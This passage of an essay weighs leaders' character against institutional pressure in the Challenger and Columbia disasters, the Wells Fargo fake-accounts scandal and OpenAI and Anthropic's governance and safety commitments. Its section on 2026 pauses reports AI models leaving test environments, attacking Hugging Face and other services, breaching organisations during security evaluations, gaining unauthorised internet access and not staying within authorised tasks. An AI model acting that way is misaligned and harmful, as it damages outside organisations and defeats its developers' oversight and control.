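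The managers could have been under schedule pressure and still sincerely believed it was safe to launch. Vaughan herself writes that production pressure played a critical role, and pressure can affect what people find convincing without making them choose to risk lives. Boisjoly's testimony is good evidence of the pressure but cannot show what the managers privately believed. Most plausibly, they were too ready to accept reassuring arguments, a real failing, but one that a test of honesty would be unlikely to detect.

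Some of the people who cared most also kept quiet out of respect for the proper roles. Boisjoly said he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer's view and then decide. He did not object when Reinartz asked for other views, though he left the room feeling defeated. Ebeling had thought since at least December that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but admitted he had not told the right people.

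### Columbia, seventeen years later

In 2003, when many of NASA's staff had been replaced since the Challenger disaster, a piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and struck its left wing. The damage caused the shuttle to break apart as it returned to Earth, and all seven crew members died, as they had on Challenger. If a few bad managers had caused the Challenger disaster, replacing them should have made a similar accident much less likely.

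Foam had hit shuttles many times before the Columbia accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that "a pattern of acceptance prevailed throughout the organization" and that NASA tolerated the foam problems without enough engineering justification. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a Space.com article, quotes the Board as saying that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". The Board also blamed schedule pressure and years of limited resources. Vaughan recalls in Columbia Magazine that, at a NASA lunch after the report came out, a woman in tears told her, "I can't believe we did this again."

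The foam and the rubber rings were unrelated parts with different faults, so the hardware alone is unlikely to explain the similarity between the two accidents. That similarity is good evidence that changing the people was not enough. However, Columbia is not an independent test of Vaughan's theory. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents in the Board's report. She had spent years developing the idea of normalised deviance, so she was well placed to recognise it but also more likely than most to interpret events that way.

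The comparison also cannot separate the organisation's influence on its managers from its selection of them. NASA may have replaced one group of managers with another equally comfortable with risk, because it continued to promote people who kept shuttles flying. A proper test would need several space agencies with the same shuttle, budget and schedule but different kinds of managers, and NASA was the only agency flying the shuttle.

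Individuals could have done something about the first accident, even though a second followed. Kilminster had initially followed the engineers' advice and refused to recommend the launch, and Hardy would not launch without Thiokol's agreement. If Lund had kept to his recommendation, Challenger would probably have stayed on the ground that morning. But the next flight would have had the same faulty joint design, and someone would have had to refuse again unless NASA stopped to fix it.

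## The Wells Fargo account scandal

The Challenger launch depended on a few people's judgement on one evening. At Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, thousands of branch employees broke the rules repeatedly between 2002 and 2016, often by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. For years the bank's leaders blamed the character of the employees they caught.

The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors and their lawyers, who conducted 100 interviews. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls such reports independent only in name, and the directors had a reason to blame executives rather than themselves. But the bank later admitted many of the same facts in the Department of Justice's *Deferred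 Prosecution Agreement* of February 2020.

### Targets, rankings and false accounts

The Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, tried to sell each customer as many products as possible, from savings accounts to debit cards. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run its regional banking since 2002, became head of the division in 2007. Senior managers set yearly sales targets and passed them down to regions and branches. They called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them.

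Each year's target started from the previous year's sales, which included accounts that nobody wanted. Suppose customers in one town want 100 new accounts a year, and the target starts at 110 and rises by 10% a year. Staff have to find 10 unwanted accounts in the first year and 61 in the fifth. Growth of 10% was not unusual. In 2002 Tolstedt told a manager who had planned for 4% to aim for between 10% and 15%, according to the *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued the notice against five former executives in January 2020.

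Managers could check every employee's sales daily. They ranked branches and regions against each other, and some called their branches several times a day. Bonuses depended partly on sales. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Employees who missed their targets could lose their jobs. The OCC alleged that the bank dismissed about 8,520 employees for poor sales performance between 2011 and late 2016. One branch manager received a formal warning after her branch reached 98% of its target in one quarter and 90% in the next.

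The bank's computers did not require proof that a customer had agreed to a new account. Employees forged signatures, ordered cards in customers' names and moved customers' money into new accounts to make them look used. One branch manager's husband, brother, father and two daughters had 81 accounts between them.

The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* gives an early estimate of up to 2.1 million unauthorised accounts. In 2017 the bank's consultants raised the figure to about 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts for 2009 to 2016.

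In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles, and it abolished the sales targets the next month. Under its 2020 agreement with prosecutors, it paid a further $3 billion in penalties. After a 38-day hearing, the OCC (2025) took final action against three of the former executives it had accused, fining them a total of $18.5 million (MLex, 2025).

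### The "few bad employees" defence

Between January 2011 and March 2016, Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 people for sales misconduct, nearly all of them branch staff. In late 2013 John Stumpf, the chief executive, learned that the bank was dismissing about 1,000 people a year for such misconduct, or 1% of the Community Bank's employees. He was pleased because he thought this meant the other 99% were doing their jobs properly. Matthew Raphaelson, who was responsible for the sales targets, wrote that the low figure showed the staff were "significantly more ethical than the general population", but admitted that he had no data to support this.

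The 1% included only people the bank had caught, and they were different people each year. The bank caught very few. According to the OCC, when the bank resumed its search for suspicious transfers in July 2014, about 30,000 employees a month showed signs of having moved customers' money to make new accounts look used. The bank referred only the most extreme 0.01% of them for investigation, or about three people a month. If the division had about 100,000 employees, as Stumpf's figures imply, nearly a third showed these signs in a single month. Some of the transfers may have been genuine, so the true share of offenders was probably lower, but it would have to be far lower to fit Stumpf's view.

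Wells Fargo's directors found that sales misconduct rose and fell with the bank's sales targets, which would not be expected if a few dishonest people had caused it. Allegations rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and the number per employee nearly tripled. Growth in the targets slowed from 2013, and by early 2016 allegations had fallen to 958 a quarter. The share of new accounts that customers funded with more than a token sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016.

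The improvement after 2013 has other possible causes. The bank improved its training and controls, and the Los Angeles Times had begun to report on the misconduct. From late 2013, bankers' pay also depended on whether the new accounts they opened had money in them, which gave them another reason to fake deposits. But suspected fake deposits became steadily rarer over the next two years, so they probably don't explain why more accounts had money in them.

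A sales campaign called "Jump into January" is a better test of the targets' effect, because it raised them for one month while most of the staff stayed the same. In every year from 2008, customers put money into a smaller share of the accounts opened in January than of those opened in an average month. January may differ in other ways, but surely the employees did not become less honest each January. Some bankers also held back genuine December accounts to count them in January, which should have raised that month's share.

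Misconduct was widespread but more common in some regions. An internal investigation in 2004 found similar problems across the company, while California and Arizona later stood out. Local managers seem to have made a difference. Los Angeles had a lower share of funded accounts than the rest of the bank until 2009, when its manager Shelley Freeman, whom witnesses described as an aggressive seller, moved to Florida. After she left, Los Angeles's share was consistently higher than the bank's. By September 2012 Florida's share was about 71%, compared with 77% for the whole division.

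The change in Los Angeles is some evidence that an individual manager's approach matters. Florida is a weaker case, because Wells Fargo had recently bought the bank Wachovia and brought its own sales system into Wachovia's branches. Freeman's approach also changed. In 2012 she wrote that rankings encouraged more bad behaviour than good, and apologised for having relied on them.

The top executives' character is harder to judge. In 2004 Tolstedt warned Stumpf that a bank that rewarded staff for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". The directors thought that she and her risk officer later withheld information mainly to deal with the problem in their own way, not to encourage wrongdoing. She declined to be interviewed, so this account of her motives is partly a guess. Allegations fell by a third between late 2013 and early 2016, while she still ran the division.

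In May 2015 Stumpf still insisted in an email that the problem was not systemic. He later agreed under oath that it was, and that senior leaders were to blame for the bank's slow response.

### How ordinary employees came to take part

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, used the term moral disengagement for the ways people with ordinary moral standards stop applying them when they take part in wrongdoing. For example, they may give the act a harmless name, play down the damage or hold somebody else responsible. Milgram's agentic state is similar to the last of these.

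*The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand, 2003) describes how corruption becomes routine when an organisation builds a corrupt practice into its everyday procedures, its members find excuses for it, and newcomers learn to see it as normal, often through small steps. At NASA, engineers and managers came to accept a technical risk they thought was tolerable. Bank employees needed excuses more than the engineers did, because the bank's rules and training prohibited opening false accounts.

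Wells Fargo had plenty of mild names for things that customers would have described more harshly.

| Term at Wells Fargo | What it meant |
|---|---|
| Solution | A product, such as an account or card |
| Gaming | Manipulating or misreporting sales, sometimes by using customers' identities without consent |
| Simulated funding | Moving money to make it look as if a customer had paid into a new account |
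| Pinning | Enrolling a customer in online banking without consent |
| Slippage | Products that customers cancelled, never used or did not need |

Investigators used some of these mild words to accuse people, so using one did not always imply approval. But the word "gaming" seems to have misled the bank's lawyers, who thought of the misconduct as employees cheating a bonus scheme and so overlooked its effect on customers.

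Until 2015, many executives believed that customers were not harmed, meaning that customers did not lose money. They had some basis for this, because the bank usually closed an empty account within 60 to 90 days, and only 1.7% of the accounts that customers never used led to charges that it did not reverse. However, according to the Department of Justice agreement, the bank collected millions of dollars in fees and interest that it was not entitled to, and some customers' credit ratings suffered. Some branch employees must have expected customers to object, because they entered false phone numbers to stop customers from finding out.

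There were also many small steps between an honest sale and a forged signature. Managers encouraged bankers to list friends and relatives as sales prospects. Bankers could sell a second account to someone who agreed to it but did not need it. One branch manager told a banker to open accounts first and confirm the customers' consent afterwards. The investigators' records mostly describe what people were doing when the bank caught them. They do not show whether those people had started with something milder, though such a progression is plausible.

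The evidence that new employees learned misconduct from others is stronger. In 2002 almost all the employees at a Colorado branch took part in a scheme to inflate its sales. Dismissing everyone involved would have left the branch with hardly any staff, so the bank got its insurer's permission to keep some of them. Managers also brought bad habits to new posts. One East Coast manager described learning on the West Coast to tell customers that debit cards came with their accounts.

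Fear was probably the main reason. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 records of employees who had lost their jobs or resigned after investigations. These employees often blamed pressure to sell and seldom mentioned bonuses. Pressure is a more sympathetic excuse than greed, but other evidence supports their account. The bank's head of investigations testified that a manager was almost certain to know if an employee missed a target, while an employee who opened a few false accounts was very unlikely to be caught. Monitoring reduced cheating in the experiments that Belle and Cantarelli pooled, but Wells Fargo mostly monitored sales, which encouraged cheating.

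Few employees received a direct order from above branch level. Only nine of the 1,341 records contain an accusation that a district manager, who supervised several branches, explicitly told employees to break the rules. Junior staff accused branch managers more often. One employee said everybody knew what it meant when a manager remarked late in the day that the branch still needed a certain number of accounts. Milgram's experimenter had to tell people to continue, but a bank can get similar results by setting a target and leaving employees to work out how to meet it.

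### Employees who refused or complained

Many employees objected. The bank had a misconduct hotline, and in August 2013 senior executives saw figures indicating that about half of the more than 7,000 complaints under investigation concerned sales. In 2012 an employee wrote to Tolstedt and the bank's chief lawyer that the targets had reached the "must cheat to achieve" level. The employee asked them not to investigate the branch, saying the fault lay with senior management.

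Managers objected too. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, repeatedly argued that the targets were too high. When Tolstedt learned that Stevens had discussed the targets with the bank's chief risk officer, she told Stevens to stop speaking to him. The directors later gave credit to leaders who had made reasonable efforts to challenge the targets.

Some former employees said the bank had punished them for complaining. The directors' lawyers had found no pattern of retaliation by April 2017, but their review was unfinished, and only three of the 11 former employees they tried to interview agreed. The bank's own employment lawyers examined files on 885 people, most of whom had called the reporting line and faced disciplinary action within a year, and thought eight of the files raised concerns. This is too little evidence to show that retaliation was rare, especially since an employer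 can easily cite poor sales as the reason for dismissing someone who complains.

Nobody knows how many employees behaved honestly throughout. With about 100,000 staff and 35% leaving each year, roughly 280,000 people would have worked in the division between 2011 and early 2016. The bank referred about 23,000 employees, or 8% of that total, for investigation over roughly this period. Some of the rest cheated without being noticed, but even by the OCC's figures, about 70,000 employees showed no sign of faking deposits in a typical month. Employees behaved differently under the same targets, so character may have mattered.

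No one knows how the honest employees differed from the others. They may have had stronger principles, been better at selling, had more reasonable managers or worked in towns where more customers wanted new accounts. Employees with savings could also risk dismissal more easily. The lawyers studied people the bank had caught and did not compare them with honest colleagues. To measure the effect of character, researchers would need employees' honesty scores from before they joined the bank, and records of what they and their colleagues in the same branches then did.

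The targets may also have changed who worked at the bank. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new recruits would cheat to keep their jobs and the other 800 would not. If 40% of the honest recruits and 20% of the cheats leave or lose their jobs each year, about 173 honest recruits and 102 cheats remain after three years. The share of cheats has risen from 20% to 37%, although nobody has become less honest. Testing the remaining staff at that point might make the bank's hiring look worse than it was, because the targets would have driven out many of the honest recruits.

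## OpenAI and Anthropic: founding commitments and later conduct

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the AI systems ChatGPT and Claude, promised to put humanity's interests ahead of profit. They made this promise when neither company had much profit to give up. Someone who trusted the founders' character would have predicted that they would keep the promise once keeping it became expensive.

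This is a rough test because nobody measured the founders' honesty beforehand, so their early statements have to stand in for it. Leaders may break a promise because they never meant it, they need money, competitors leave them little choice, or they have sincerely changed their minds. Often several of these explanations fit the same decision.

### OpenAI's promises about money and rivals

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. They wrote that it would develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They also said they would encourage researchers to publish their work and share any patents with the world.

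The promise of openness was weaker than it sounded. Within weeks of the announcement, Sutskever wrote to Musk and the other founders that it would make sense to be less open as AI became more powerful, and Musk agreed. Sutskever's reason was respectable, since he worried that an unscrupulous developer could use whatever OpenAI shared. But people who judged the founders by their announcement did not know that some of them already expected to become less open, and OpenAI did not publish the email until 2024.

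The founders came under more financial pressure than they had expected, because donations could not pay for the computing power they wanted. In 2017 they discussed setting up a for-profit company. According to emails that OpenAI later released, Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. He left the board in early 2018. In 2019 the others created a company controlled by the nonprofit and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

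Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit, so the founders kept part of their original promise. But they now had investors who expected a return. Greed could have led them to choose this structure, and so could a sincere belief that a laboratory without billions of dollars would have no influence on how AI developed.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project with similar values if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the promise would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

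OpenAI has never announced that it has applied this clause. It has not clearly broken it either, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is. But while the 2018 clause proposed leaving a close race, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety rules, included plans for staying in one. It allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only after making sure that the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully.

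### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than humans. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years.

The words "by that date" limited the promise considerably. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubled its total every year, the 20 units it owed the team would fall from 20% of the total to 5% in two years. But the team does not seem to have received even that share. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Leike said on leaving that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI then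 disbanded the team.

ChatGPT had become a success a few months before the promise, and serving its users took the same chips that the safety researchers needed. Competition and money are therefore likely explanations. Dishonesty is possible too, but an executive could have made the promise sincerely and then decided, week after week, that a product launch was more urgent. As with the damaged seals at NASA, nobody would have had to make a single choice between safety and products.

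### Altman's removal and the exit agreements

OpenAI's main protection against a leader who put something else before its mission was the nonprofit board's power to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

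The directors' complaint was about Altman's character. One of them, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Sutskever, another of the four, testified in 2025 that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He admitted that much of his evidence was second-hand. Within three days of the dismissal, he had publicly expressed regret for his part in it.

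A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board reviewed Altman's dismissal. According to the company's summary, the firm found that trust had broken down, that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the directors' complaints.

Either the directors were right about Altman and OpenAI's protection against an untrustworthy leader failed the first time anyone used it, or people who had worked closely with him for years misjudged him. Four votes were enough to remove him, but employees and Microsoft could undo the decision because the laboratory was worth little without its staff. Many employees were loyal to Altman, many also expected to sell shares at a high price, and the board had given them hardly any explanation.

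Six months later, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were most of their wealth. The practice was hard to reconcile with the charter, in which OpenAI had said its main duty was to humanity, because former employees are among the few people who can tell the public about a company's dangers.

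Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to the shares and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as executives often do. OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements within days. Competition explains this episode less well than the others, since a company can protect its trade secrets without banning criticism. Either someone senior wanted to prevent criticism or nobody senior checked what the lawyers had written.

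### The change of corporate form and Musk's lawsuit

By 2024, investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap on returns. In December OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would own part of the company but no longer control it. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring took effect that October. It removed the cap on investors' returns and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release.

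The nonprofit kept control partly because outside officials had legal authority over it. It is unknown whether Altman would have preserved that control anyway. The control may matter less than it appears to, because nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still states the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But the 2015 ambition to work without needing a financial return does not fit a company that investors valued at $852 billion, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

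Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without telling him. He had given the charity $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He asked the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. Ruwitch (2026) reports that the court could also have made OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

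On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, the jurors therefore never considered whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises. Musk's lawyers soon asked for a separate judgment that he could appeal. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language analysis that follows the case into August, the court had not granted one, and his competition claims and a mediation were continuing.

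OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk, who owns the rival xAI, was using the courts to slow a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. His motives do not affect whether the accusation is true, but they matter to the question of character because he was also a founder who had spoken of benefiting humanity, and OpenAI says he had wanted to control a for-profit version himself.

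### Anthropic's trust

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. He has denied that they left because of the Microsoft deal. In a 2024 interview, he said that pursuing their own vision with people they trusted was more productive than arguing with someone else's. The founders were thus relying partly on their own character when they started the company.

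An early decision supported that bet. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by spring 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company gave up the chance to be first in a very profitable market, though nobody knew then how profitable it would be.

Anthropic's founders offered outsiders reasons beyond their own character to trust the company. In 2023 they described the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees would have no financial stake in Anthropic and would gradually gain the right to elect most of its directors. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance investors' interests with a stated public purpose.

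Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows how much power the trust has. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven. The trust elects three directors. Other shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold a majority of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the agreement of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control. If the other six split evenly, the deciding vote belongs to a director whom the founders could have blocked. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

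The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to act through the directors, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees would do this by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave.

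Founders who trust their own judgement more than that of investors or outside trustees might well choose this arrangement with good motives. It protects the mission from shareholders much better than from the founders. That may be an advantage if the founders have sound character, but if they don't, the trust can do little until enough of them have left.

### The promise to pause

In March 2023, Anthropic said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models and its safety measures. *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible* (2024), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage and asks whether Anthropic had followed through.

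The first plan became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the next level of safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. But eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for that level, which no longer required protection against some employees with inside access.

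Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

Suppose, for example, that Anthropic is two months ahead of its nearest competitor and pauses for six months. The competitor then reaches the same capability two months after Anthropic would have, so the pause delays the most advanced AI by two months and leaves Anthropic four months behind. If Anthropic had been second to begin with, its pause would not have delayed the most advanced AI.

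The calculation assumes that competitors would continue at the same speed. If they are hurrying partly to keep up with Anthropic, a pause would gain more time. A public pause would also give governments unusually strong evidence of danger. Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise, so their existence cannot explain why it changed its mind. But it had become less hopeful that others would accept similar rules. Several companies published their own frameworks, but no law obliged them all to pause together.

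The change may well have been sincere, but an investor who cared only about returns would also have recommended it. A promise to pause is most informative about character when a competitor is close behind, because that is when it is hardest to keep. Anthropic withdrew the promise for exactly those conditions, before the public had seen it pause under the old rule.

Other decisions are difficult to explain by money alone. In the same week, Anthropic refused the US Department of Defense's demand to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Yet in a leaked 2025 memo about accepting money from Gulf states, Amodei told staff that "No bad person should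 ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

The sums have since become much larger. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Whoever runs the company will have to keep growing it to pay for them.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, after their AI systems acted outside the limits their developers had set.

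| Company | What had happened | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In July its models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services | Training meant for models it would release, and its largest planned training runs | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest runs |
| Anthropic | Its models had breached three organisations during security evaluations | External security evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks in August |
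| OpenAI | In September a research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

These decisions are evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition, since neither company waited for its competitors to agree to stop too. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", both of which a company with close competitors has a reason to avoid. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

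But a commercially minded leader would probably have paused too. OpenAI's models had attacked another company, so OpenAI faced possible lawsuits, public anger and new regulation. A developer whose models leave their test environment also risks its own systems and secrets. Airlines ground aircraft after a serious fault for similar reasons, and few people take that as proof of the chief executive's good character.

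The pauses were also limited. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest runs were paused. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after testing its defences and repairing the weaknesses it found. In the first part of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found further weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

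A pause to fix a known fault is easier to justify to investors than one that could last until someone solves an open research problem. Anthropic's original policy could have required the second kind. Neither company has yet paused indefinitely over a danger that had harmed nobody while a competitor was about to overtake it.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators whatever others did, and Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment.

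A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work with access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted material.

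Anthropic had therefore carried out a fuller version of the plan for independent evaluation it had announced three and a half years earlier. CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but that Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient.

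METR also had such access for a separate review that started earlier in the year. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

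METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings as showing that Anthropic had passed the point its policy calls dramatic acceleration. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company would publish its own analysis. When a company interprets its own threshold, how strict the threshold is depends on the people interpreting it, and even well-meaning people can easily find reasons why it does not yet apply.

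Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the stated purpose was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He gave a commercial reason and a safety reason for them, and both are reasons to hide the same facts.

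Amodei was therefore asking the industry to slow down while his own company sped up. The two are consistent if he believes that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to others. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic will not slow its progress unless the rest of the industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI increasingly does the work of improving AI. Until there was an agreement, a leader who sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would act the same way as one who only pretended to want it. They would behave differently only if an agreement were within reach and Anthropic had to give something up to get it.

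### Whether some leaders resist corruption

People who worry about AI disagree about how much a developer's conduct depends on who is in charge. One side argues that people differ greatly in how easily power corrupts them. Leaders who resist it also change the incentives around them by hiring people who will contradict them, rewarding staff who report bad news and giving away powers they might later misuse. Somebody has to set an organisation's incentives, so it makes little sense to explain its conduct by incentives alone.

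The founding of both companies supports part of this. OpenAI's founders gave a nonprofit board the power to dismiss them, and Anthropic's founders created a trust that no investor had asked for. The evidence on executives and financial advisers also suggested that leaders' conduct is modestly related to what happens in their firms. But people who can design incentives can also change them later, as OpenAI did when it removed the cap on profits and Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy on pausing.

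The usual reply is that outsiders cannot tell which leaders are hard to corrupt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 founders are. If 18 of these 20 speak earnestly about safety, and so do 40 of the other 80 because it attracts staff and investors, only 31% of the founders who speak this way are hard to corrupt. That is higher than 20%, but earnest talk is still weak evidence to rely on when so much is at stake.

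Sacrifices can be better evidence of character than words. If 12 of the 20 who are hard to corrupt would give up a large profit for safety, and only 8 of the other 80 would, then 60% of those who give it up are hard to corrupt. But an act is weaker evidence when everyone has a reason to do it. If the same 12 would pause training after a damaging security incident, and so would half of the other 80, then only 23% of those who pause are hard to corrupt. On these numbers, Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 would be stronger evidence about its leaders than any of the pauses in 2026.

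Large promised gifts are less reliable than they look. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was known for planning to give away nearly all his fortune, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of stealing billions of dollars from customers. People who intend to do good with money or power can also find it easier to excuse how they get it. Asking a leader about his intentions will not reveal this kind of self-deception.

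Leaders of new companies also tend to select themselves. The founders of AI laboratories came forward with a plan and persuaded others to follow, rather than being chosen by a committee for their trustworthiness. Starting a company this way takes unusual ambition and confidence in one's own judgement. Those qualities are compatible with integrity, but they can make people slow to accept that they should have less power.

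Even close colleagues can find it hard to judge a leader's motives. In September 2017, after almost two years working together, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman about who should run the planned company. They feared Musk's terms would give him sole control of AGI. They told Altman they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive so much, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

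Character still has some use as a guide despite this reply. A documented deception should lower trust in a leader, as a record of misconduct does for a financial adviser. But good intentions are much harder to confirm than bad conduct, and the people with the most evidence of those intentions are usually employees who own shares in the company.

### Two companies in one race

Comparing the two companies cannot show how much their conduct depended on character and how much on competition. Researchers would need to compare good and bad leaders under both strong and weak competition. OpenAI and Anthropic have competed in the same market at the same time, and each is a large source of the pressure on the other. If both weaken a promise, the cause could be strong competition or a weakness of character that their founders share.

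OpenAI and Anthropic are not independent cases. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, chosen colleagues there and absorbed the idea that safety-minded people should build the most powerful AI before others do. Whatever attracted them to OpenAI may have shaped both companies.

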